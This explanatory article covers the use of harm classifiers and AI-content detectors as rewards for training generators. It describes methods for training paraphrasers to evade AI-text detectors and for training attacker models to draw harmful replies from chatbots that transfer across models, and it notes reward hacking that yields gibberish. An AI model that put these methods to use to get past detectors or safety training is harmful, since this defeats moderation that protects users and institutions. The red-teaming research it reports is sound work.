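# Harm classifiers and AI-content detectors as rewards for training attack generators

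## What classifiers and detectors measure

Harm classifiers and content detectors are programs that give a numerical score to a piece of text, an image or a recording. A harm classifier scores how harmful, offensive or policy-breaking a text is. Online platforms use these scores to moderate comments, and AI companies use them to screen chatbot prompts and replies. A content detector scores how likely it is that an AI system made the item. Schools, publishers and moderators use detectors to choose material to review. Anyone who can obtain either kind of score can also use it to train a generator, a model that produces text, images or sound, to raise or lower that score.

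OpenAI's GPT-2 detector has been used both to recognise AI text and to train a model to get past detectors. OpenAI released it in 2019 with the largest version of GPT-2, and it recognised about 95% of that model's output. The company wanted to help research on detection, but conceded in the same announcement that the release would also help adversaries evade detection. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a model to paraphrase AI text, rewarding it for lower scores from two published detectors, one of which was OpenAI's.

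A detector's job is similar to that of the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, two models train together. The discriminator learns to tell generated items from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. It is unclear whether anyone who publishes a detector is in effect supplying a discriminator for someone else's training loop. The answer depends largely on what the detector's scores measure and how well they measure it.

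### Harm classifiers

The Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the standard harm classifier in research for most of the past decade. It gives a short text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and finds the score hard to interpret. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its labelling scheme let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either the rudeness or the expected effect alone. The score expresses the model's confidence, scaled to a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, a proportion not found on any real forum. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of annotators would object, and it does not measure how severe the insult is.

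Perspective also scores text without information about the sender, the target or the rest of the conversation, so a slur gets the same score whether it is abuse or a joke between friends. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

OpenAI's moderation model has a broader scope. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it accepts text and images and returns an overall yes/no flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories such as harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Each score measures a kind of content, and even a careful reply about weapons may contain a lot of it.

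Most recent harm classifiers are language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta built by fine-tuning a general model (training it further on a narrower task). Llama Guard takes in a written list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories. Since a language model computes a probability for every word it might write next, the probability of that first word also serves as a numerical score.

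Judging the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately matters because a chatbot can answer an alarming question harmlessly or an innocent-looking one dangerously. Llama Guard's designers criticised the older moderation services for ignoring this distinction. The guard models that *TRACE* (2026) evaluates can judge both sides of a conversation, and at least one can also judge the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

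With older classifiers, a company that revised its policy had to collect new examples of violations and retrain, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone may download, instead classifies content according to a policy the user supplies. The same model can therefore score the same text quite differently under different policies.

### Detectors for text

*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) divides text detectors into trained classifiers, tests based on a language model's word probabilities, and watermark checks.

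A trained classifier learns from labeled examples. OpenAI built its 2019 detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) fine-tuned five such classifiers. They separated human from AI answers almost perfectly when the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, but all five did worse on a different collection. Such classifiers learn whatever features distinguish the classes in their training examples, and some of those features are specific to one generator or subject.

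Word-probability tests need no labelled examples, except sometimes to set a cut-off. They run a finished text through a language model and look up how probable the model found each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. The simplest summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens. Low perplexity means predictable text, and Baidya and colleagues found that current AI output is systematically more predictable than human writing.

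Other tests refine the idea. *AEyeDE* (2026) explains that GLTR also uses each token's rank among the model's candidates and the model's uncertainty at that point. Fast-DetectGPT compares the tokens in the text with alternatives the model would typically have produced in their place; most substitutions tend to make AI text less probable. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related language models, which helps with texts that are hard to predict only because their subject is unusual. All of these scores measure predictability, so they indicate authorship only as long as people write less predictably than machines.

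A watermark check looks for a hidden statistical pattern that a generator's owner has built into its word choices. It can't detect text from a generator without a watermark, so Tufts and colleagues left watermarks out of their tests.

### Detectors for images and sound

Image detectors look for either visible flaws or statistical traces. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists the flaws that revealed early face swaps: a blurred seam where one face meets another, a head at the wrong angle, missing reflections in the eyes, and badly drawn teeth. Better generators produce fewer of these flaws, so detectors that rely on them have become less effective.

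Statistical traces are invisible to a viewer. Many GANs enlarge a small internal image step by step, which leaves regular patterns in the pixels and frequencies that a neural network can learn to recognise. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in stages, do not leave the same patterns, so detectors built for GANs often fail on their images. A newer method, DIRE, has a diffusion model reconstruct an image and measures how much the result differs from the original, on the hypothesis that the model reconstructs generated images more accurately than photographs. A common way to detect fake speech is to turn the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and train an image-style network to tell real from fake.

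Lee and colleagues also note that published detection methods show the people who build generators what makes a fake detectable. For example, a developer who reads about missing eye reflections can fix them without running the detector.

### Thresholds and error rates

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. Suppose a school runs a detector on 1,000 essays by students and 1,000 by an AI system, and sets the threshold so that 10 of the student essays score above it. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of human essays wrongly flagged, is then 1%. If 200 of the AI essays also score above the threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is 20%. Researchers call this 20% figure the TPR at 1% FPR.

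AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without choosing a threshold. If every AI essay is paired with every student essay, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the AI essay has the higher score. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the 200 AI essays above the threshold outscore every student essay, and each of the other 800 outscores all but 150 student essays. The AI essay then scores higher in 200 × 1,000 + 800 × 850 = 880,000 of the 1,000,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. This is fairly high, yet the detector misses four in five AI essays. To catch the rest, the school would have to lower the threshold until it falsely accused 150 students. The measures differ because AUROC averages over every possible false positive rate, while a school can tolerate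 only very low ones.

Real detectors behave like this. Tufts and colleagues report one with an AUROC of 0.89 on a task where it caught less than 20% of AI text at 1% FPR. Before training any attack, Ranganath and Ramesh measured four detectors on nearly 15,000 AI texts from MAGE, a public benchmark that covers many subjects and generators:

| Detector | AUROC | AI texts caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
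| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 0.806 | 20.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.705 | 36.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.661 | 38.8% |
| MAGE's own detector | 0.983 | 84.3% |

Excluding MAGE's own detector, which has an advantage on its own benchmark, the detectors' ranking by AUROC is the reverse of their ranking by AI texts caught. OpenAI's detector also falls far short of the 95% reported in 2019, though that figure was for GPT-2's output alone. Some detectors missed most AI text even without an attack, so any claim that an attack "defeated" a detector has to be compared with a baseline like this.

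Detection depends as much on the kind of AI text as on the detector. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four language models write texts from scratch and also rewrite texts by people. At 1% FPR, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of the texts written from scratch but only 30.8% of the rewritten human texts, although its AUROC on the latter was still 0.874. When the models rewrote their own output, it caught 78.3%. The models changed more of the wording when they rewrote human text, so who wrote the original may not explain the whole gap. An ordinary request to rephrase a human draft was enough to lower detection this much, without any attempt to evade it.

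It is unclear whether a detector should flag a student's essay that an AI system has polished. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that developers should build detectors for particular uses, because a policy against any AI involvement requires different labels and measures from a policy against mostly AI-written text. The paper also found high false positive rates in Pangram, a detector trained specifically to keep them low.

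A detector's false positive rate (FPR) can also change when the same threshold is applied to new data. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) set thresholds for a 1% FPR on peer reviews from one AI conference, ICLR, and applied them to reviews from another, NeurIPS. Binoculars' FPR stayed close to the target, at 0.9%, but GLTR's rose as high as 10.6%.

Choosing a threshold can be difficult even on a single collection of texts, because a lower threshold catches more AI texts but also flags more human ones. OpenAI published a newer text classifier in 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that 26% of the AI texts and 9% of the human texts in the company's test set scored above 0.98, the threshold for the label "likely AI-generated". Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would have caught 54% of the AI texts but also flagged 30% of the human ones.

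### Attackers, targets and access

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. People can do it by hand, or they can train an attacker model, a generator meant to make another model fail or to get past a detector. When the aim is to draw out harmful replies, the attacker model writes a prompt, the model under attack (the target model) answers, and a harm classifier scores the answer, with a high score counting as success. When the aim is to get past a content detector, there is usually no target model. The detector scores the attacker model's own output, and a low score counts as success.

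Training tries to increase a reward based on the classifier's or detector's score, so faults in the score become faults in the reward. A harm classifier that flags refusals as harmful may reward an attacker model for provoking refusals. A detector that measures predictability rewards unpredictable prose, whether or not it resembles human writing.

How directly an attacker can use a score depends on which of three levels of access they have. With access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the attacker has a complete copy. The weights of Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's 2019 detector are all available. With score access, the attacker can submit items and get a number back, as with Perspective or OpenAI's moderation service. Ranganath and Ramesh used only score access, although they could have used the weights. With verdict access, the attacker sees only a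 coarse label, such as yes or no.

OpenAI withheld the weights of its 2023 classifier for AI-written text and offered a web page that returned one of five labels instead of a probability. In the announcement, which users quoted in the forum thread *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!*, OpenAI acknowledged that anyone could still find ways around the classifier by optimising against the web page.

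## How a score trains a generator

### The training loop

An attacker optimises against a detector by repeating a few steps many times. The generator writes a batch of outputs, the detector scores them, and the attacker's software converts each score into a reward. A training algorithm then changes the generator's weights slightly to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable, and the updated generator writes the next batch. The attacker may not need the detector after training. For example, the paraphraser that Ranganath and Ramesh trained writes one version of each text without using a detector.

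A score can train a generator through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from rewards for its own outputs instead of copying examples. RL suits text because it needs only the score. An attacker who has a neural detector's weights can also calculate how a tiny change in the input would change the score. For images, this calculation shows directly which pixel changes would lower the score, but words cannot change by a tiny amount.

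The simplest reward for evading a detector is 1 minus its score. Ranganath and Ramesh subtract a weighted average of two detectors' scores from 1. They add a smaller term for preserving the meaning of the source text, because a model rewarded only for evasion might output nothing or irrelevant text.

### The objective and its solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a generator maximises expected reward by producing only the highest-scoring output. This holds even for a perfect reward, because any probability left on the second-best output lowers the average reward. Earlier experiments in translation, summarisation and storytelling had shown a milder form of this effect, in which text became less fluent and less varied.

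The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. Training then tries to maximise

objective = E[r(x)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is an output, r(x) is its reward, and p(x) and p₀(x) are its probabilities under the new and original generators. E is the average over the new generator's outputs. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two generators behave identically, and large when the new one often produces outputs that the original would almost never produce. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

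The objective has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that p* maximizes the objective. Rewriting r(x) in terms of p* turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on the new generator, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when p equals p*.

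Training multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the results. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the original generator as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An output that the original generator could never produce stays impossible, however high its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to every reward for a given prompt leaves the solution unchanged. A reward of 1 minus the detector's score therefore gives the same result as a negative multiple of the score, as *MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, 2026) uses, provided that β is scaled to match.

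### A worked example

Suppose a generator can answer a prompt in only three ways. It usually writes a typical AI paragraph, sometimes writes a plainer one, and very rarely produces a third output that the detector almost never flags. The reward is 1 minus the detector's score.

| Output | Original probability | Detector score | Reward | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
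| Typical paragraph | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Plainer paragraph | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Third output | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

At β = 1, the exponential factors are 1.05, 1.82 and 2.59. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 0.946, 0.164 and 0.026, and dividing by their total, 1.136, gives the new probabilities. The average detector score falls only from 0.89 to 0.85. At β = 0.1, the third output has a factor of about 13,400 and makes up 78% of what the generator writes, and the average detector score falls to 0.13.

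The detector's average score is 0.13 whether the third output is a good paragraph in an unusual style or gibberish. The attacker has succeeded if it is a good paragraph, but if it is gibberish, weak regularisation has let the generator evade the detector without writing anything meaningful.

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama 2 against GPTZero, a commercial detector. The weakest of the three KL penalties they used gave the best evasion but produced nonsensical text. Similarly, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that image generators learn to produce unrealistic visual artifacts that still earn high rewards, across all the reward functions it tests.

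A strong KL penalty prevents some of this but not all. A generator that always wrote the third output would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, from the original model. At β = 1 the resulting penalty far exceeds the reward of 0.95, but at β = 0.1 it is only 0.46, which is less than the reward. The penalty also protects less against bad outputs that the original model wrote more often. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that it penalizes a model for writing outputs that were improbable under the original, but not for abandoning good outputs the original also produced. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the original already produced them. For an evasion attack, such a shortcut might be a single odd style that one detector misses.

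A real model may be unable to represent the ideal solution exactly. In that case, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β can push training towards a model that repeats an ever smaller set of high-reward outputs.

### Learning from pairs and from groups

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids calculating it. Rearranging the solution gives

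r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z

In the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels out. DPO therefore learns from pairs, each consisting of a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, and minimises

loss = −log σ( β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l)) )

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where both started. This is ordinary training on a fixed dataset, and the attacker can collect all the detector's scores beforehand.

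Nicks and colleagues had Llama 2 write two continuations of each prompt and marked as preferred the one that the detector scored as more human. They had also tried the scores as direct rewards in general-purpose RL, which worked much worse. Their pairs record only which text scored better. In the worked example, the third output beats the typical paragraph by 0.90 and the plainer paragraph beats the typical one by 0.55, but DPO treats the two comparisons alike. The generator therefore learns from the order of the scores, and its new probabilities need not match those in the table.

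Gu and colleagues instead use a human-written text as the preferred example in each pair and the model's own attempt at a human-sounding version as the rejected one. They keep the attempt only if the detector still flags it, so a yes/no verdict is enough.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics problems, learns from larger sets of answers. For each prompt the generator writes a group of outputs. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage:

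advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. It limits the size of each update and adds the KL penalty separately. Older methods trained a second large model to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

A group of four outputs from the worked example might contain three typical paragraphs, with rewards of 0.05 each, and one plainer paragraph, with a reward of 0.60. The typical paragraphs would each have an advantage of −0.58, and the plainer one would have 1.73. If all four paragraphs are typical, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the detector's scores. At the start of training, 43% of groups of eight would contain only typical paragraphs, and only about 8% would include the example's third output.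 A rare output, whether a clever paraphrase or gibberish, has no effect until the generator happens to write it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods because it depends on comparing outputs within a group.

The exponential solution is only an approximation for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so magnifies small differences between them. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the KL penalty therefore has less effect as a generator concentrates on a single output, which is when the penalty would be most useful. The same β can give weaker protection under GRPO than the formula suggests.

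Since mid-2025, researchers have extended GRPO to generators of images, video and speech. Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers on the subject in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. Sampling takes more compute for these generators, since one image can take dozens or hundreds of denoising steps. The standard samplers are also deterministic once they have their starting noise, which limits the variety within a group. Flow-GRPO, the first method of this kind, therefore adds randomness during sampling. The reward usually comes only when the image is complete, so the algorithm has to spread the credit over all the denoising steps.

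### A perfect detector as the reward

Suppose a detector learns from equal amounts of human text and text from the generator under training, and becomes perfectly calibrated for each individual text. That is a strong condition. A detector that gave every text a score of 0.5 would be calibrated on average, but useless. With the ideal detector, the probability that a text x is human is

p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p₀(x))

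The odds that it is human are therefore p_human(x)/p₀(x), and the log-odds, the logarithm of those odds, are log(p_human(x)/p₀(x)). With the log-odds as the reward and β = 1, the solution becomes

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp( log(p_human(x)/p₀(x)) ) = p_human(x)

The original generator's probabilities cancel, leaving exactly the distribution of human text. This requires only that the original generator could already produce everything people write, however rarely.

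For instance, suppose people write the three outputs of the worked example with probabilities 0.200, 0.799 and 0.001. A perfect detector would give them AI scores of 0.82, 0.10 and 0.91, so the gibberish gets the highest score. Training on the log-odds at β = 1 would give the generator exactly the human probabilities. The scores in the original example could not have come from a perfect detector, because they imply human probabilities of 0.047, 0.135 and 0.19, which add up to 0.37 instead of 1.

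Researchers have used the same relationship to improve generators when there is no detector to evade. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) combined a language model with a classifier of real and generated text, and *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (2020) proved an equivalent result for image generators. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich et al., 2026) turned the relationship into an RL method by training a discriminator to separate real images from a generator's and using its log-odds as the reward. For one generator, SiT, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62. FID is a standard measure of distance from real images, and lower is better.

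If nine-tenths of the training texts came from the generator, Bayes' rule would lower every log-odds value by the same amount, log 9, and the solution would not change. The solution does depend on β. At β = 0.5 it is proportional to p_human²/p₀, so texts far more typical of people than of the generator become more common than they are in human writing. The result also fails if the reward is 1 minus the score instead of the log-odds. That reward lies between 0 and 1, so at β = 1 the exponential factor cannot exceed about 2.7, however human a text looks.

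The detector must also have been trained on text from the generator it is scoring. At best, OpenAI's 2019 detector estimates how much more likely a text is to have come from a person than from GPT-2. A different model trained against it learns to avoid patterns typical of GPT-2's text, which may not appear in its own.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues gave their discriminator only the features that a separate, pretrained image model extracts, because it might otherwise separate real from generated images by irrelevant artifacts. They prove that the ideal outcome is then the smallest change to the generator's distribution, measured by KL divergence, that gives those features the same distribution as in real images. Whatever the features don't capture stays unchanged. By the same reasoning, a detector that measures only predictability could at best train a generator to write as predictably as people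 do.

A generator therefore has to imitate human writing to beat a perfect detector, but it may beat a flawed one just by exploiting its flaws. A low score does not show which it did.

### GANs and frozen detectors

In a GAN, the detector changes as well. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, define a game in which the discriminator D outputs the probability that an item is real. D tries to maximise, and the generator to minimise,

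E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

The discriminator takes one or more training steps on fresh outputs from the generator, then the generator takes one, and the cycle repeats. If both models are flexible enough and the discriminator stays close to optimal as the generator changes, the game has a single solution, in which the generator matches the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything.

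Training against a frozen detector is half of the GAN training loop, because the detector's scores are used to improve the generator but the detector itself is not updated. Nicks and colleagues describe their training against OpenAI's 2019 detector as very similar to one round of generator improvement in a GAN. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may end up producing only a few different outputs.

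With the KL penalty, a perfect frozen detector would be enough in the ideal case. The detector's log-odds compare human text with the original generator's text, and the penalty discourages the generator from moving away from that original. Without the penalty, the same reward would drive the generator towards whichever text had the highest ratio of human to machine probability. If the detector is flawed, training may also lead the generator to kinds of text on which nobody has tested the detector.

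Updating the discriminator that supplies the reward can make training more stable. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained smaller models to answer like GPT-5-Chat, with a discriminator's score as the reward. With a frozen discriminator, the model began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while training with an updated discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps. Their discriminator judged whether GPT-5-Chat had written a reply, so the result does not show how well an AI-text detector would work as a reward.

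An attacker can also build the training loop without a published detector. In *Making DeepFakes more spurious*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to remove traces of forgery from fake faces, using several discriminators of their own. Each discriminator covered one kind of trace, such as visible anomalies, frequency patterns or noise. They needed real and fake images but no access to the detectors they later tested. A published detector saves an attacker some of this work, depending on how good the detector is.

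### The sign of the reward

The same algorithms can serve opposite purposes, depending on the sign of the reward. Red teamers reward high harm scores, while developers who want a safer chatbot reward low ones. To train a generator to evade a detector, developers reward low detector scores. In 2022, drug-design researchers reported that reversing the sign on a toxicity predictor had made a generator of candidate medicines produce toxic molecules instead.

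In a guarded system, a harm classifier called the guard blocks the replies it flags, so the reward for an attack generator needs to rise with harm and fall when the guard detects it. One possible reward is a judge's harm score minus the guard's. This reward would always be zero if the same classifier did both jobs. With two classifiers, it is high when the judge scores a reply as much more harmful than the guard does. The guard may have missed something harmful, or the judge may have raised a false alarm about something harmless. Such false alarms also affect red teaming without a guard.

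### When a detector counts as a discriminator

Calling a detector the discriminator in someone else's training loop can mean anything from its scores being usable as a reward to the detector being half of a working GAN. Four tests show how far the description fits a particular case.

1. *The attacker can score enough samples.* Nicks and colleagues used up to 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 scored texts, for a single model. The training run that Ranganath and Ramesh describe implies about 240,000 paraphrases, each scored by two detectors. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this for the cost of computing, while the owner of an online detector can charge for queries or limit them.

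2. *Scores differ among the attacker's own candidates.* Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, note that a change in the discriminator affects GRPO only if it changes the order or relative spacing of scores within a group. A detector can be very accurate and still fail this test, if it gives all the candidates the same score. Small differences are enough, however. AI scores of 0.9990 and 0.9999 look almost identical, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, and GRPO would magnify the gap in any case. If the detector's owner rounds both to 1.00, the difference disappears.

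3. *Gains survive on held-out detectors at equal quality.* If the generator has learned only one detector's quirks, its advantage should shrink on detectors outside the reward. Ranganath and Ramesh kept two detectors out of training for this purpose. Quality has to stay equal because gibberish might lower several detectors' scores at once. Passing is still weaker evidence than it looks: detectors that all measure predictability share a weakness, and a generator could exploit it without writing more like a person in any other respect.

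4. *Someone retrains the detector on the new outputs.* This is what separates a GAN from training against a fixed target. The detector's owner might do it in order to catch the new attack, or an attacker with a copy of the weights might do it to get a better reward. It need not happen at every step. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) updates its discriminator only when recent outputs have fooled it well enough. Retraining on the latest outputs alone can also make a discriminator forget mistakes that the generator used to make and could make again, so Ma and colleagues mix in older ones. A company that updates its detector once a year with examples from current humanizers is running the same loop, very slowly.

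## Attackers trained on harm classifiers

Automated red teaming adds a target model to the training loop. The attacker model writes prompts, a harm classifier scores the target's replies, and the attacker's reward rises with the score. In most versions, training requires only the target's replies, so the target can be a commercial chatbot whose weights are secret.

In this loop, an attack succeeds when the harm classifier flags the target's reply. The defence that the attacker has to get past is the target's training to refuse, not the classifier. A perfectly trained attacker would get a flagged reply every time, so a company that ran the same classifier on its chatbot's replies would block every reply the attacker obtained.

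### The first experiments

Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced the approach at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and their attacker was also Gopher. Before training the attacker, they had it write 500,000 questions that might open a conversation. The classifier flagged the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive.

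The team then tried to raise that share. Showing the attacker examples of questions that had worked helped, and so did fine-tuning it on them, but RL helped most. The reward was

reward = −log(1 − s)

where s is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 when s is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99, so the attacker keeps gaining as the classifier becomes more certain.

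With the weakest of three KL penalties, over 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker had settled on variations of one hypothetical question. With the strongest penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. The classifier that supplied the reward also determined which replies counted as offensive, so part of the increase in offensive replies may come from its mistakes.

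### Why variety collapses

To repair a chatbot, a developer needs to find many different ways it fails. Training an attacker to maximize reward works against this, because the attacker gets the most reward by repeating its best output. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) suggests two causes of this repetition. First, once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, training makes those prompts increasingly likely. A stronger KL penalty slows this down, but it also keeps the attacker close to its original model, which may be bad at red teaming. Second, the reward doesn't favor new prompts, so even an attacker that still chooses at random can keep choosing among the same few successes.

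Collapse can also make an attack fail. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained one GPT-2 model to write prompts that made a larger one, the target, produce toxic text. The reward combined a harm classifier's confidence with a diversity term, the average distance between the target's internal representations of the prompts in a batch. With both terms, 31% of the target's completions were toxic, compared with less than 1% of the text it wrote unprompted. Without the diversity term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of two common words, and none of the completions were toxic. The attacker had probably narrowed its output before it found anything that worked.

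Newer models' attacks also become less varied, though less drastically. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter attacker only for success, while also training the target to resist. In each of three runs, after 24 updates to the attacker, its attacks on a given harmful request were only 61% to 63% as spread out as the untrained model's. The success rate was still rising, so a red team that tracked only that number would have missed the loss of variety.

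### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to pay the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Their reward is

harm score − KL cost + entropy bonus + novelty rewards

The entropy bonus rewards randomness in the attacker's choices. The two novelty rewards fall when a prompt resembles those the attacker has already written during training, so the attacker receives less reward each time it repeats a successful prompt. One reward measures overlap in short word sequences. The other measures similarity in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's content.

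Simpler changes did not work as well. Hong and colleagues tried several KL penalties, but none produced prompts that were both effective and varied. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased variety but not to the same level. The entropy bonus alone made little difference.

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from novelty rewards in attacks on a small instruction-following model. An attacker trained with plain RL succeeded in 88.5% of its attacks and scored 0.037 on a measure of varied wording. With novelty rewards, the variety score rose to 0.570 and the success rate was almost the same, at 86.8%.

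Zhao and colleagues' own method raised the variety score to 0.746 at the same success rate, with two changes. First, once the average harm score reaches a threshold, training stops raising it and focuses on variety, because a reply that scores 0.96 is hardly more useful to a red team than one that scores 0.83. Second, the method compares each new prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours among earlier prompts. If the novelty reward is averaged over thousands of earlier prompts, one more barely changes it, so the attacker can repeat an unusual prompt and still be rewarded.

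Novelty rewards have a mixed record against models with safety training. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that led Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to give replies their classifier rated as toxic, although the classifier also gave high scores to some harmless replies. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the same kind of attacker found no successful prompt against that model. The second team used Llama Guard to judge replies, so the difference in classifiers may partly explain the difference in results.

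### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues instead changed what the attacker learns to do. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If ten prompts are equally good, a reward-maximizer loses nothing by writing only one of them, while a perfectly trained GFlowNet writes each of them equally often. The reward for a prompt x is

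R(x) = exp( (1/β) × average of log s ) × p₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here s is the classifier's probability that a reply is toxic, averaged over several replies, and p₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing the prompt. The second factor favours natural language. The constants β and γ set how much each factor counts. Training minimises

loss = ( log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) )²

where p(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing the prompt and Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero only when p(x) equals R(x)/Z, so the attacker pays for writing a good prompt too often as well as too rarely.

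With γ = 1, this is also the ideal distribution for RL with a KL penalty when the reward is log s. Ordinary RL trains on the prompts the attacker currently writes, so it can't keep learning from a type of prompt the attacker has stopped writing. The GFlowNet loss, however, can use prompts from any source, including ones stored earlier in training.

On its own, the method struggled against safety-trained targets, where few prompts earn any reward. Only 12% of its prompts succeeded against Google's Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every first-stage prompt that was both effective and natural, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original attacker on them. This raised success to 85%. In the runs they timed, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second took two.

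The larger gain was on models not used in training. Plain RL succeeded with 98% of its prompts against Gemma-2b-it. Of ten other models, it succeeded with 91% against one, a Mistral model, and with none against the other nine. This all-or-nothing pattern is to be expected from an attacker that writes almost the same prompt every time. The two-stage attacker succeeded with 23% to 77% of its prompts against the ten models. Another two-stage attacker, trained against Llama-2-7b-chat, succeeded with 65% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) has since extended the method to attacks in Turkish.

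### A separate goal for each attack

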